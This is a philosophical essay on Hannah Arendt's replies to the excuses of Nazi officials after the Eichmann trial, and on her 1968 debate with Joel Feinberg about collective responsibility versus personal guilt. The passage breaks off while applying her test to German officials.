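Eichmann's lawyer argued that his client had been a tiny cog in the machinery of murder. In steps, the defence runs:

1. In a bureaucracy each employee performs a function, and anybody with the right training could perform it instead.
2. Eichmann was such an employee and did not make the decisions.
3. People are responsible only for what they decide.
4. Therefore Eichmann was not responsible for the murders.

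Arendt accepted much of this argument. She wrote that only Hitler made political decisions in the Third Reich, that he was correct to call himself the one irreplaceable man in Germany, and that everyone else in public affairs was a cog. But she rejected the third step. Political scientists may talk of cogs, because they want to know how a government works and whether it is a good one, and for that purpose it hardly matters who holds which post. A criminal court has to establish whether a particular person committed the crime, and why. If he answers that the system did it, the judge will ask why he became a cog in it, or why he remained one. If he blames his superiors, he has to name them, which makes them possible defendants too.

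Arendt wrote that a court turns the cogs in a system back into people. The court can still consider the system, but only as a circumstance of the crime, just as a judge may take a defendant's poverty into account and still convict him of theft.

One could object that a court has to assume that defendants are responsible for their acts, and that this assumption does not prove they are. Arendt more or less conceded this. In her preface to the German edition, printed with two essays about the book in Arnsberg and Scheffler (1964), *Zu Hannah Arendts „Eichmann in Jerusalem“*, she wrote that people can dispute whether deterministic explanations of behaviour are right, but that no trial could take place if judges adopted them. Her better reply comes from the judge's second question. A person acts when he takes a job and keeps it, even if the job then leaves him nothing to decide. The strength of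 this reply depends on whether he could have left, and the Nuremberg judges had already found that officials in the security police could resign if they gave up their careers.

In 1944 Arendt doubted that the law could deal with the paymaster of Majdanek. By 1964 she thought courts could and should try such people, though she still could not say what punishing them was for. They were unlikely to kill again, prison would hardly improve them, nobody could expect their sentences to deter the next such regime, and, as she had told Jaspers in 1946, no retribution could match the crime. But letting them go, she wrote, would be intolerable to our sense of justice.

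### "Someone else would have done it"

Defendants usually added that they were easy to replace. They argued that the victims would have died whoever held the post, and that nobody is to blame for an act that makes no difference. Arendt granted that they could have been replaced, but in the German preface she compared such a defendant to a criminal who cites his district's crime statistics and argues that, since so many crimes happen there every day, somebody had to commit them.

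The comparison works because predicting that someone will commit a crime does not change who committed it. If another man had signed Eichmann's orders, that man would be guilty of signing them. Nearly every official could also make the same plea, so accepting it would leave only Hitler to blame for murders in which thousands of people took part.

The argument that someone else would have done the job has more force for an official who is still deciding what to do and wants as few people as possible to die. He needs to know who would replace him, because a crueller successor might kill more people and a lazier one fewer. The defendants in the postwar trials had seldom made that calculation, though some officials claimed they had.

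### "I stayed to prevent worse"

After the war, Arendt heard the lesser-evil argument "in endless variations." Officials said that the crimes would have gone on without them, and that only people on the inside could soften the regime's measures or help some of its victims. They argued that anyone facing two evils has a duty to choose the lesser, so those who stayed had acted responsibly, while those who resigned had thought only of their own souls.

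Arendt doubted that many of them had stayed for this reason. It would have made political sense for people planning an early coup, because short of military defeat only insiders can overthrow a totalitarian regime. But the people who talked this way were rarely conspirators and were usually civil servants whose expertise Hitler had inherited from the Weimar Republic. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, later took them over without much difficulty.

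Arendt also thought that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". The Nazis took advantage of this by introducing anti-Jewish measures gradually. People accepted each one, arguing that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse could have happened. An official who reasons like this compares the next measure with a slightly harsher one, and never with the eventual outcome of all the measures.

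Finally, Arendt cited religious teaching. Someone had told her that the Talmud forbids a community to surrender one man to save the rest.

These replies support different conclusions. If people tend to deceive themselves about lesser evils, they should be suspicious of the lesser-evil argument, but it may still sometimes be sound. Jaspers made this kind of objection to the professor who stayed to reform things from within. If the Talmudic rule is right, the argument is never sound, however many people would be saved. Arendt used both replies and did not choose between them. The Talmudic rule is especially hard on the Jewish councils, whose members gave up some lives under extreme duress in the hope of saving others. In Arnsberg and Scheffler, Wolfgang Scheffler, a historian of the persecution, judged her verdict on the councils untenable as she stated it.

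Some officials did save lives by staying in their posts. In the autumn of 1943 the Germans planned to seize the Jews of Denmark. Georg Duckwitz, a Nazi Party member who dealt with shipping at the German legation in Copenhagen, learned the date and told Danish politicians, who warned the Jewish community. Most of Denmark's nearly 8,000 Jews hid and then escaped by boat to Sweden, and the Germans caught only a few hundred in the raid. If Duckwitz had resigned in protest in 1940, he would have had no warning to give. Arendt knew the story and described with some admiration how the German authorities in Denmark had sabotaged their orders from Berlin. She can fairly reply that Duckwitz saved people by betraying the operation, not by carrying it out more gently.

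Hans Calmeyer is a harder case for Arendt. He was a German lawyer in the occupation administration in The Hague who decided petitions from people who said the authorities had wrongly registered them as Jews. He accepted much evidence he had reason to think false, and historians credit him with saving about three thousand people. But he could not have kept his post if he had approved everyone, and the Germans could deport the people he turned down. Unlike Duckwitz, who broke the rules of his job to save people, Calmeyer saved them partly by doing his job. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, later honoured both men.

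Under the Talmudic rule, Calmeyer should have resigned. But a stricter man would probably have replaced him, and most of the three thousand would have died, so it seems wrong to say that he had a duty to leave. Arendt's other replies still hold up fairly well, because they explain why his case is so unusual. Calmeyer could point to particular people who were alive because of what he had done in office, while the typical civil servant who said after the war that he had prevented worse could name nobody. Even if Calmeyer was right to stay, that would not cancel what he owed to the people he rejected, and an official who is tempted to think it does has started to forget that he chose an evil.

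### "I obeyed orders"

Eichmann said that he had never belonged to the circle of leaders and had never hated Jews, and that, as Philosophy Now's *Eichmann in Jerusalem* summarises his plea, he was guilty only of obedience. Behind this lay an argument that Arendt found in all the postwar trials:

1. No state or organisation can survive unless its members obey their superiors and the law.
2. Obedience is therefore a political virtue.
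3. The superior decides what to do, and the subordinate merely obeys.
4. So the subordinate has shown a virtue, and the blame belongs to his superior.

Arendt objected to using the word "obey" for free adults. A child or a slave obeys because he would be helpless if he refused to cooperate. But a leader of free adults depends on them. He can start an enterprise, but he would be helpless without many others to join in and carry it through. An adult who is said to obey is therefore supporting the leader and his aims. Arendt wanted judges to ask defendants "Why did you support?" instead of "Why did you obey?"

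Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem* ends with a speech she thought the judges should have made to Eichmann. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2025) reprinted part of it under the title *In politics obedience and support are the same*. She grants, for the sake of argument, that only misfortune made him a willing instrument of mass murder. But she says he still carried out the policy and therefore actively supported it, since "politics is not like the nursery".

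Arendt was writing soon after the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported that most of his volunteers at Yale kept giving a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* reads her essay as an implicit answer to Milgram, although she never mentioned his work. His volunteers felt that they were obeying. On Arendt's view, they were also accepting the experimenter's right to give such instructions, and they could have withdrawn that acceptance by leaving.

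Arendt's idea of support is too broad to establish guilt by itself. She wrote that in a totalitarian society nobody could hold a job of any public significance, even in acting or sports journalism, without being implicated in what the regime did. That may be true, but a football report contributes much less to a deportation than a railway timetable does, and she offered no way to measure the difference. "Support" is the right word for the work of the clerk who wrote the timetable, so he cannot claim that he only obeyed. How guilty he was still depends, as Jaspers thought, on what he knew and how much his work contributed.

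Arendt was almost as dissatisfied with the courts' answer to the plea of superior orders. Judges held that a soldier must refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful. After soldiers shot Arab villagers at Kfar Kassem for breaking a curfew that the villagers apparently knew nothing about, an Israeli military court held that unlawfulness should fly over such an order like a black flag. But a soldier recognises such an order because it differs from the ones he usually receives, and Eichmann's usual orders were murderous. The order that struck him as irregular was Himmler's instruction in the autumn of 1944 to stop the deportations.

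The Jerusalem judges pointed out, and Arendt reported in her preface to the German edition of *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, that Germany had never repealed its rule against carrying out plainly criminal orders. But an official in 1942 who looked to others to see what the law required would have found ministers, judges and policemen cooperating in the murders. Arendt concluded that the courts were demanding, without acknowledging it, that people judge for themselves what is right even when the law and everyone they respect tell them otherwise, and she was not sure everyone could do this.

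### "Everyone is guilty"

Some people defended officials by extending the accusation to all Germans, or to all of humanity, which made it seem unfair to pick out one man and hang him. In his play *The Deputy*, Rolf Hochhuth had recently accused Pope Pius XII of keeping silent about the murder of the Jews. One critic replied that there were grounds for serious accusation, but that "the defendant is the whole human race". Eichmann himself offered to hang himself in public as an atonement. Arendt thought he wanted to be a scapegoat, and that the court was right not to make him one.

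Arendt answered that "where all are guilty, no one is". The Harvard Crimson reported that in a lecture version of the essay in March 1964, she called collective guilt "senseless" and a whitewash for the people who had actually done something. The slogan is false as a general rule, because if ten men commit a murder together, all ten are guilty. It holds only for the kind of guilt she had in mind, collective guilt, which applies equally to a murderer and a baby. She thought it the height of moral confusion that after the war innocent Germans had told each other how guilty they felt while hardly any of the criminals showed remorse.

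The philosopher Martin Buber opposed Eichmann's execution partly because it might expiate the guilt many young Germans felt. Arendt replied that if Germans too young to have done anything, like a child born in 1940, felt guilty, they were wrong, confused or playing intellectual games. But she did not think they could ignore what had happened. In the German preface she accepted a collective political *Haftung* (liability), as Jaspers had, and wrote that each government must repair the wrongs of the one before it as far as possible.

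A more modest version of the excuse was that nobody who was not there can judge. Arendt answered that this would rule out both courts and the writing of history. Nor does judging a wrong imply that one would have behaved better. German Jews, she remarked, all condemned the wave of Germans who went over to the Nazis in 1933, and though they might well ask themselves how many of them would have done the same if the Nazis had let them, she thought their judgement no less justified. Scheffler had a better objection, that she applied what everyone had learned by 1945 to people who had to act before they knew it. This can reduce someone's guilt for joining the party in 1933, but it does little to reduce the guilt of a man who was filling trains to Auschwitz in 1944.

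### Powerlessness and the people who refused

Arendt accepted one excuse, powerlessness. Political responsibility requires at least some political power, she wrote, and people who have none cannot be responsible for the state of the world. She thought admitting one's powerlessness took a certain honesty, because it was more comfortable to imagine that one was doing some good.

Jaspers had already accepted powerlessness as an excuse for the silent citizen. It doesn't excuse the official who signed deportation orders, because powerlessness excuses people only for failing to prevent a crime, and he was helping to commit one. Even if he couldn't prevent the deportations, he could have refused to sign. A court might excuse him if someone had threatened to shoot him for refusing, though Arendt denied that the threat would make his act morally right. She quoted her friend the novelist Mary McCarthy,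 who said that a man who points a gun at you and orders you to kill your friend "is tempting you, that is all". Few of the defendants claimed to have acted from fear.

Arendt wanted to know what made the small number of Germans who had refused to take part in public life different. They had asked themselves whether they could live in peace with themselves after doing certain things. They did not expect their refusal to change anything, but they would not murder because they did not want to live with themselves as murderers, and some chose to die when the regime tried to force them. Their principles were no better than their neighbours'. She thought that respectable people with firm moral standards had been the first to give in, since they exchanged one set of rules for another about as easily as people change their table manners.

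Arendt traced this back to Socrates, who held that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it and saw thinking as a silent conversation with oneself. Anyone can have that conversation, educated or not. She trusted doubters more than people with fixed values, because doubters are used to examining things and making up their own minds.

This is a good moral standard for someone whom the regime is asking to do something terrible. It cannot serve as a political standard, because a person can meet it while the deportations continue on schedule. It covers what he must not do, but not whom he should hide or warn, or how he might help bring down the government. Arendt herself held that the only Germans who avoided legal and moral guilt were those who had refused "political responsibility of any sort". The philosopher Gertrude Ezorsky had already complained in 1963, in an essay that New Politics later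 reprinted, that Arendt had no faith in the political efforts of ordinary people and relied instead on a few individuals with moral principles.

Arendt gave a partial answer when she asked her audience to imagine what would happen to a dictatorship if enough people acted "irresponsibly" and withheld their support, which she compared to civil disobedience. But this is a different reason for refusing, and because it depends on many people doing the same, it gives little encouragement to someone who has to decide alone. To make refusal politically effective, people have to find one another and agree to refuse together, which a totalitarian government works to prevent. Arendt did not explain how they could do this.

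### What Eichmann said in Argentina

The refusers' test works only for people who ask themselves the question, and Arendt thought Eichmann never had. In the German preface she wrote that he was thoughtless rather than stupid, that he had no motives apart from an unusual eagerness to get ahead, and that he had never pictured to himself what he was doing. For months he had sat opposite a German Jew in the police interrogation, pouring out his heart about why he had never risen above lieutenant colonel in the SS. She called this the banality of evil. She did not mean that such men are common, and she had no patience with people who wanted to discover an Eichmann in each of us.

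Eichmann had talked very differently before his capture. In 1957 Willem Sassen, a Dutch Nazi living in Argentina, recorded long interviews with him for a planned book. The web page *More Than You Want To Know* reports over 1,000 typed pages of conversation and 500 pages of handwritten comments, and dates the discovery of the original tapes to 1998. The philosopher Bettina Stangneth spent ten years on these papers and recordings for *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, published in German in 2011 and in English in 2014. *Taking the Banality Out of Evil*, Beckerman's interview with her, summarizes her findings that Eichmann was deeply antisemitic and committed to the Nazi race war, understood exactly what he was doing, and lied so well in Jerusalem that he deceived Arendt. A reviewer in Tablet concluded that Arendt's book now belonged in the dustbin of history.

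Arendt knew some of the Sassen material. *Life* magazine printed long extracts from it in November and December 1960, and the Hannah Arendt Center's *Excerpts from the Sassen Papers* (2013) argues that these were important to her understanding of Eichmann. She said she also had seventy pages of notes that he had written for the interviews. But the historian Richard Wolin, in a review that the blog Not in the Heavens (2014) reposted as *The Banality of Evil*, pointed out that she had already formed her view of Eichmann's character when she wrote to Jaspers on 2 December 1960, four months before she saw him. Scheffler, too, had warned in 1964 that Eichmann had largely constructed his professed "idealism" for the court.

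Eichmann may have exaggerated his zeal to a roomful of Nazis in Buenos Aires, just as he later hid it from his judges, so what he did during the war is better evidence. *Eichmann's Not So Banal Evil*, a review of Stangneth's book in First Things, notes that he often went beyond his duties to get Jews deported, and enjoyed it. When Himmler ordered a halt in 1944, Eichmann complied reluctantly or not at all. A man who cared only about promotion would surely have obeyed the head of the SS. Arendt thought Eichmann regarded Hitler's will as the law and Himmler's order as a breach of it, but even that implies more conviction than she usually allowed him. Stangneth seems to be right that he acted from conviction.

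If so, Arendt was wrong that Eichmann had no motive except his career and that he did not realise what he was doing. Her theory of thinking also loses its main example, because Eichmann had reasons for what he did and filled hundreds of pages with them. She could reply that repeating an ideology is not the kind of thinking she meant, but then she would need a way to identify real thinking other than by its good results. Stangneth herself calls the concept of banal evil indispensable in the interview with Beckerman. It may well describe other people, but that has to be settled case by case.

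Arendt's replies to the excuses do not depend on her portrait of Eichmann. In the speech she wrote for the judges, they consider only what he did, not his inner life or motives. She argued that he was guilty even if, as he claimed, bad luck had made him an instrument of other people's plans, and he would be guilty of more if that claim was a lie.

Arendt's essay suggests that Eichmann was a poor test case. She wrote that the moral question hardly arises for convinced supporters of the regime, who could feel defeated but not guilty. It arises for people who helped with the crimes without believing in them, such as the paymaster at Majdanek or the civil servants who served Hitler and then Adenauer.

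## Responsible without being guilty: Feinberg and Arendt in 1968

The officials Arendt answered after the Eichmann trial had all done something, but she also accepted that Germans who had done nothing shared a political liability. She said little about why until December 1968, when she explained her reasons in reply to a paper by the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg at an American Philosophical Association symposium. Both papers were called "Collective Responsibility", as was a 1948 article by the British philosopher H. D. Lewis, who denied that collective responsibility exists in morality.

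### Lewis on blame

Lewis (1948) held that nobody can be morally responsible for what someone else does, and he thought no ethical principle was more certain. He called the opposite view "barbarous". He argued that if people literally shared responsibility, praise and blame would apply to everyone equally, and one person's life would not differ morally from another's. He was thinking partly of theologians such as Reinhold Niebuhr, who taught that sin is universal. But he also applied the point to Germany. He wanted people to ask what they could reasonably have expected of the average German citizen, instead of what Germany had done as a nation.

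In his view, even a joint crime is really several crimes. He imagined a burglary with a hardened thief, a reluctant novice, an acquaintance who supplies information because he has a grudge against the victim, someone who covers the escape, and a receiver who sells the goods. Each is guilty in proportion to his own part, and the man with the grudge may be the worst of them even though he never entered the house.

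Lewis knew that innocent people often suffer for what the guilty did. A teacher who cannot find the culprits may punish the whole class, and reparations burden infants and people not yet born. He accepted that such measures might be necessary to discipline an aggressor and compensate its victims, but he thought they only showed how crude society's methods are. A prime minister who offers to "take the blame" for his chief of staff accepts political damage, and if anything he deserves credit for it.

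So Lewis could have accepted the Allies collecting reparations from the child born in 1940 while denying that she was morally responsible for anything. That position makes it hard to explain why she should pay and a Swiss child of the same age should not, since Swiss money would have helped the victims just as much.

Lewis also held that people are morally guilty only of conduct they thought wrong. That claim goes well beyond rejecting collective guilt, because it implies that a Nazi who murdered with a clear conscience was not morally guilty.

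### What can pass from one person to another

Feinberg (1968), in *Collective Responsibility*, started from the ordinary case in which one person is liable for a harm. Three things are then true:

1. He did the harmful act, or what he did or failed to do contributed substantially to the harm.
2. He was in some way at fault.
3. The faulty part of his conduct is what caused the harm.

Feinberg used the term "contributory fault" for cases in which a person contributed to a harm, was at fault, and contributed to the harm through that fault. An unlicensed driver who hits a child despite driving perfectly well meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the missing licence did not cause the accident.

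The law often relaxes these conditions. Strict liability, as with the keeper of the tiger, does not require fault. In vicarious liability, one person is at fault and another has to pay. For example, an insurer that guarantees an employer against a new clerk's dishonesty must cover the loss if the clerk embezzles money and vanishes. An employer must often compensate people whom a careless employee injures, even if the employee disobeyed orders and the employer had hired and supervised him properly. Feinberg gave two reasons for this rule. The employer usually has more money, and the rule encourages employers to choose workers carefully for dangerous jobs. The first reason would apply to any rich stranger, but the second applies specifically to the employer. Lewis had offered no comparable reason in the case of the German child.

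Only the liability passes to the employer. Feinberg argued that guilt consists in deliberately breaking a rule, so nobody can acquire it through someone else's act. He thought people had believed in vicarious guilt because the idea of guilt had always included that of debt, and a third party can pay a debt. The German word *Schuld* means both guilt and debt. A theologian who says that one man bore the guilt of others can intelligibly mean that the man paid what they owed, but not that he committed their sins.

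Feinberg was also wary of vicarious punishment. He could imagine a voluntary scheme in which fathers agreed in advance to serve their sons' sentences. He thought it might even strengthen families, but that its drawbacks would outweigh that benefit. He thought it would normally be barbarous to punish superiors for crimes their subordinates committed entirely on their own initiative.

### Four ways for a group to be liable

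The simplest form of group liability is liability without fault, where a whole group answers for what one or a few of its members did. In medieval England each man had to belong to a group of neighbours who guaranteed his good behaviour. If he committed a crime and they did not hand him over, each of them paid a fine. Feinberg did not think this system barbarous, because everyone knew the rule in advance, neighbours who worked side by side could keep an eye on each other, and there was no professional police force. He concluded that such liability is fair only if the group has real solidarity and its members have prior notice of the liability and some control over the people they answer for. Modern neighbours seldom meet these conditions, so Feinberg rejected collective criminal liability for modern societies, but he denied that individual responsibility was an eternal law of reason.

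Feinberg used "solidarity" to mean shared interests, mutual affection and a common fate. He thought its best sign is that people feel proud or ashamed of what others in the group do. Lewis had explained such pride partly as a belief that we share our relatives' good qualities. Feinberg replied that this cannot explain why an immigrant is proud of the American way of life, or why an opponent of a war is ashamed to wear the same uniform as men he believes guilty of atrocities. An American who hates his country's foreign policy is ashamed of it, while a European who hates it just as much is merely angry. Feinberg added that he could not feel ashamed of seventeenth-century slave traders, because he felt no tie to white people as such.

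In the second form, every member has the same fault but only one of them causes harm. A man drinks heavily at a party, drives home at his usual speed and hits a pedestrian. Many other people drive home from parties in the same state and hit nobody. Feinberg held that only this driver is guilty of the injury, but that "it does not necessarily follow that he is more guilty" than the others (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*). That article objects that only he is morally responsible for the accident. Feinberg could agree, because he was comparing how bad the drivers were, and the lucky ones were just as careless. He still thought courts should not hold the lucky ones liable, since nobody can prove how a person would have behaved in circumstances that never arose.

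Third, every member may have contributed to the harm. In Feinberg's example, a thousand good swimmers lie on a beach and watch a man drown. Traditional common law holds none of them liable, partly because a general duty to rescue might send a thousand people into the water at once. Feinberg thought this argument was insincere. In his view, each swimmer should look around and help if too few others have gone in.

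Feinberg put joint crimes under the same heading. In his example, two men rob a bank after a respected friend approves the plan and another lends them guns. A driver helps them get away, and the driver's uncle hides them on his farm. All six are guilty of the robbery in different ways. A neighbour who finds out, disapproves and does nothing is guilty of a lesser offence. An old acquaintance sees suspicious bulges in the robbers' pockets but walks on because he doesn't want to get involved. He has broken no law, but Feinberg was willing to call him a moral accomplice.

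Feinberg found it much harder to place himself. He asked whether paying taxes for the Vietnam War made him like the man who lent the guns, and whether staying away from demonstrations made him like the people who kept quiet. He thought it was harder to decide how voluntary his contribution was than to measure it, because the state jails people who refuse to pay. He regarded failure to resist in Nazi Germany as wholly involuntary, since the only alternative was pointless self-sacrifice.

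In the last form, the group is at fault although perhaps none of its members is. In Feinberg's example, Jesse James, alone and armed, robs a carriage full of train passengers. If they had rushed him together, they would have overpowered him, though he might have shot one or two. Feinberg thought nobody could blame any single passenger for not being a hero, but the group had failed to organise itself. Cooper (1968) took statements that blame a group seriously because people often make them without being able to name anyone in the group, and a list of names would not mean the same thing. There are exceptions, since a schoolmaster who blames the Third Form for his grey hair may just mean Johnny, Mike and Charlie.

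Feinberg's other example was a philosophy department that admitted a weak student because two professors promised to supervise him. A year later, one had left and the other had died. Nobody else would take him on, so the department broke its word. If someone had forced it to keep its promise, a professor who had promised nothing would have had to read the dissertation. A group can be at fault even when none of its members is, but holding the group liable puts the burden on its members.

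### Arendt's two conditions

Arendt had some difficulty with Feinberg's paper, but she agreed firmly that people can be liable for things they have not done and cannot be guilty of them. She wanted, in words that Herzog, in *Hannah Arendt's Concept of Responsibility*, quotes, "a sharper dividing line" between political responsibility and personal guilt. She therefore reserved the term collective responsibility for cases that meet two conditions:

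1. The person answers for something he or she did not do.
2. The reason is membership in a group "which no voluntary act of mine can dissolve".

A business partnership fails the second condition, because a partner can end it when he likes. Feinberg had named business partnerships among the groups in which collective responsibility comes naturally. Most of his other cases fail too.

| Feinberg's case | Do members answer for what they did not do? | Are they bound to the group? |
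|---|---|---|
| Medieval neighbours | Yes | Yes, the law compelled them to belong |
| Swimmers on the beach | No, each failed to help | No, they are strangers |
| Bank robbers and helpers | No, each played a part | No |
| Train passengers | Partly, since the failure was the group's | No, they get off at the next station |
| Philosophy department | Yes, for their colleagues' promise | No, a professor can resign |

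The first condition can count against accused people as well as for them. Feinberg took up Dwight Macdonald's claim that violence against Black people in the American South, including lynching, was a true folk activity, in which the whole white community took part or passively sympathised. Feinberg thought all southern whites could be held collectively responsible except outcasts who had broken with the system. By Arendt's standard, this is not collective responsibility, because a man who joined a mob or cheered it on is guilty for his own conduct. He cannot replace that guilt with a milder-sounding share of responsibility for what the South did.

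Arendt was mainly interested in nations. Sánchez Muñoz (2009), in *Political Responsibility in the Construction of the Public Realm*, reports her view that governments assume responsibility for what their predecessors did, both good and bad. People answer for the sins of their fathers, though they are not guilty of them, much as they benefit from their fathers' merits. Arendt saw this as a burden that comes with living among other people. Nobody can act politically alone, and anyone who acts with others must also bear the consequences of what they do.

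Only people who belong to no political community are free of political responsibility. As Herzog shows, Arendt had already written in 1951 that "complete lack of responsibility" is a mark of the stateless, whose opinions and actions count for nothing because no state recognises them. She thought even the slaves of antiquity had belonged to a community in a way that stateless people did not. She had been stateless herself for years before she became an American citizen. A stateless refugee who steals a coat is guilty of theft, but no government acts in her name, so she has no public deeds to answer for, and Arendt thought this kind of innocence a calamity.

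### The self and the world

Arendt connected guilt with morality and responsibility with politics. She took moral questions to be about the self, like the question that Germans who refused to take part in the crimes had asked themselves. Political questions are about the world people share, where it matters that the wrong does not happen, no matter who would have suffered it or how innocent any individual is.

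Herzog concludes that political responsibility has no moral connotation for Arendt, while Sánchez Muñoz writes of a collective responsibility that is both political and moral, though never legal. Herzog's reading better fits the distinction Arendt drew in 1968. Even on that reading, a citizen can be morally at fault for ignoring her political responsibility. If she hides her income to avoid paying her share of reparations, the evasion is her own act, and people can blame her for it.

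### White guilt and the Vietnam War

Arendt said her point was worth making loudly at a moment when "so many good white liberals" were confessing to guilt about the treatment of Black Americans. She compared them to the Germans who had cried "We are all guilty" after the war. Her argument can be set out in steps:

1. Guilt refers to an act and singles out the person who did it.
2. Someone who says that all of us are guilty is not singling anyone out.
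3. If people accept what he says, they lose sight of the difference between those who did the wrong and those who only belong to the same nation or race.
4. The culprits benefit, because nobody is looking for them in particular.

The first two steps follow from Arendt's definition of guilt. The third and fourth are claims about what happens when people confess together, and the evidence from Germany is mixed. According to Norbert Frei, denying collective guilt helped Germans justify amnesties. So a collective denial could protect culprits at least as well as a collective confession. In both cases, people argue about the nation instead of about what particular individuals did.

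Arendt's comparison is also a little unfair to the white liberals. A young German could not have done anything about the deportations, whereas segregation was still part of American life. If a white homeowner had signed an agreement never to sell to a Black family, Arendt's argument would clear him of guilt for slavery but not for signing the agreement.

McGary (1986), in *Morality and Collective Liability*, tried to identify what people in this position are liable for. He wrote about practices such as an estate agent selling one house in a white street cheaply to a Black family so that the neighbours panic and sell. He argued that a person is liable for an unjust practice if she knew or should have known about it and either identified with those who engaged in it or did not dissociate herself from it, unless keeping quiet was part of a reasonable plan to prevent worse harm. Dissociating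 herself usually requires her to act and to stop profiting from the practice, and how much she must do depends on her influence and the risk she would run. This standard is more useful than a general confession. But it holds people liable for their own failure to dissociate themselves, so on Arendt's terms it is a theory of guilt, with lesser penalties than a court's.

Others still wanted to use the word guilt about Vietnam. In a discussion printed in *Partisan Review* (1972), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton defended what he called a "rather delicately stated version of collective guilt". He defined guilt as "the anxiety of responsibility" and thought people needed it to survive, because technology and bureaucracy were numbing them to what their weapons did. He appealed to Jaspers, whom he read as urging Germans to identify with all German behaviour. Another speaker answered that people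 who already feel guilty find it inviting to join others in being a racist or a sexist, and that there was "something evasive" about this.

Lifton had a point about numbness, since people who feel nothing about a war are unlikely to stop it. But he arrived at collective guilt by redefining guilt as an anxious feeling of being answerable. People can feel that way without having done anything wrong, and "shame" would describe the feeling just as well. The veterans he discussed did not need the new definition, because they had fought in the war and could ask themselves what they had done there.

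### Améry's resentment

Jean Améry asked what talk of collective guilt does for the victims, a question Arendt hardly considered when she asked what it does for the guilty and the innocent. He was born Hans Mayer in Vienna, to a Catholic mother and a Jewish father, and joined the resistance in Belgium. The Germans arrested him, tortured him and deported him to Auschwitz. In 1966 he published the essay "Resentments" and *The Experience of Torture* in the same book.

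Améry wrote that he had felt no resentment while the world still treated Germany as an outcast. According to *Two Forms of Resentment*, his resentment began only when West Germany quite suddenly became respectable and prosperous. Feller, in *Revolt Against Time*, finds that he resented the perpetrators, a society that wanted to move on while enjoying what it had gained from the crime, and time, which was on the perpetrators' side. Améry thought his resentment had a moral purpose, to keep the crime a moral reality for people who would rather have left it to historians, and he did not treat it as an illness he ought to get over.

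Améry agreed that collective guilt is nonsense if it means the Germans had a single mind and will. But he kept the phrase as a rough statistical statement about the sum of what individual Germans had done, failed to do, said and kept silent about. He remembered a few Germans who had treated him decently in those years, but he thought they were too few to alter the total.

A sum of individual guilt is consistent with Arendt's distinction, because every part of it belongs to a particular person, and the child born in 1940 adds nothing. Most Germans in the American survey of 1946 had accepted something close to this view. Arendt's sentence "where all are guilty, nobody is" does not refute it, since the view does not imply that all were guilty or that they were equally guilty.

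The phrase "collective guilt" is useful to a survivor. If a court convicts forty men and everyone else is innocent, he seems to have been the victim of only those forty. But he remembers neighbours who looked away and clerks who stamped his papers, and he wants the country to admit that there were a great many of them. Still, knowing that many people were guilty doesn't tell him whether the stranger next to him on a train was. Améry's version of collective guilt can support a demand that German society remember and pay, but not an accusation against any particular German, and in conversation it is very easy to move from the demand to the accusation.

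Améry's view of young Germans was closer to Arendt's than one might expect. He did not call them guilty, but he thought they could not claim Goethe as part of their inheritance and leave out Himmler.

### Can a citizen leave?

Taken literally, Arendt's second condition is false of most states, because people emigrate and change citizenship. She answered that someone who leaves one community has to join another, and so exchanges one set of responsibilities for another. A partner or employee who leaves a firm need not join another firm. The contrast with a partnership therefore still holds, but in a weaker form, because people can leave a particular state but can hardly live without one.

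The exchange has odd results. Thomas Mann became an American citizen in 1944. On Arendt's account, he then stopped answering for Germany and began to answer for the United States, including what it had done to Black people before he was born. Yet in 1945 he still counted Germany's disgrace as his own. A German who emigrated in 1946 to avoid paying for the war would also owe nothing once he became a citizen elsewhere. By contrast, a partner who leaves a firm usually still owes his share of the debts it ran up while he belonged to it. It seems reasonable to hold emigrants to the same standard for what their state did while they were adult members, even if no tax office can collect from them.

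It is also unclear which group Arendt had in mind. In a 1964 interview that Herzog discusses, she distinguished the group a person is born into from groups that people join or organise. Nobody can change having been born to German parents, so the first kind meets her condition. But if descent were enough, the daughter of German emigrants to Brazil would be responsible for what Hitler did, and the basis for responsibility would be close to the one Macdonald had attacked in Mann. Responsibility for what a state does makes more sense if it rests on citizenship, which people can change, though not easily.

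If citizenship alone is enough for political responsibility, victims can share responsibility for the wrongs done to them. The West German constitution of 1949 allowed Jews whom the Nazis had stripped of their citizenship to reclaim it. By Arendt's two conditions, a survivor who did so and settled in Frankfurt would share political responsibility for the crimes against her own family. A Black woman who was a citizen of Mississippi, and whom local officials prevented from voting, would also share responsibility for the laws that excluded her. In 1964 Arendt had said that political responsibility requires at least some political power, which excuses the woman in Mississippi, but her two conditions of 1968 do not include power.

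The two statements are compatible if they apply to different times. People are not responsible for failing to prevent a wrong they had no power to prevent. But once they can vote, they share responsibility for what their state does about that wrong now, including whether it compensates its victims. The survivor in Frankfurt then has a small say in compensation, and her taxes pay a little of the money that she and others receive. That is strange, but it does her no great wrong, and nobody is accusing her of anything.

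This still does not explain how merely belonging to a state can create a duty, and Iris Marion Young later argued that membership alone cannot do so. One alternative is to base the duty on fault. *Reparative Justice* (2018) proposes that duties of repair may rest on weaker notions of fault than punishment does, provided that the duties are also less burdensome. Such faults, including the failure to dissociate that McGary describes, would give many adult Germans of 1945 a duty of repair. But people without fault would owe nothing, so the duty would disappear as the guilty generation died, even if the victims were still waiting for repair.

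Feinberg's example of a philosophy department suggests a better explanation. The department owed the student a supervisor because it had promised one, and it remained the same department when its professors changed. A state also outlives its citizens. It owes its victims because of what it did to them, and its present members pay because the state has no other way to pay. On this view, membership determines only who helps pay the debt, which is the question Lewis could not answer about the Swiss child.

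### The four Germans by Arendt's test

An official who signed deportation orders is guilty of signing them, and his political responsibility adds nothing to the case against him. Arendt wrote in 1964 that Eichmann's judges had to consider only his guilt, although he was certainly politically responsible too.

The railway clerk also fails Arendt's first condition, because he drew up the timetables himself. If he knew where the trains were going, he resembles the driver in Feinberg's bank robbery. If he only suspected it and preferred not to ask, he is more like the acquaintance who noticed the bulging pockets, although the acquaintance, unlike the clerk, had not helped.

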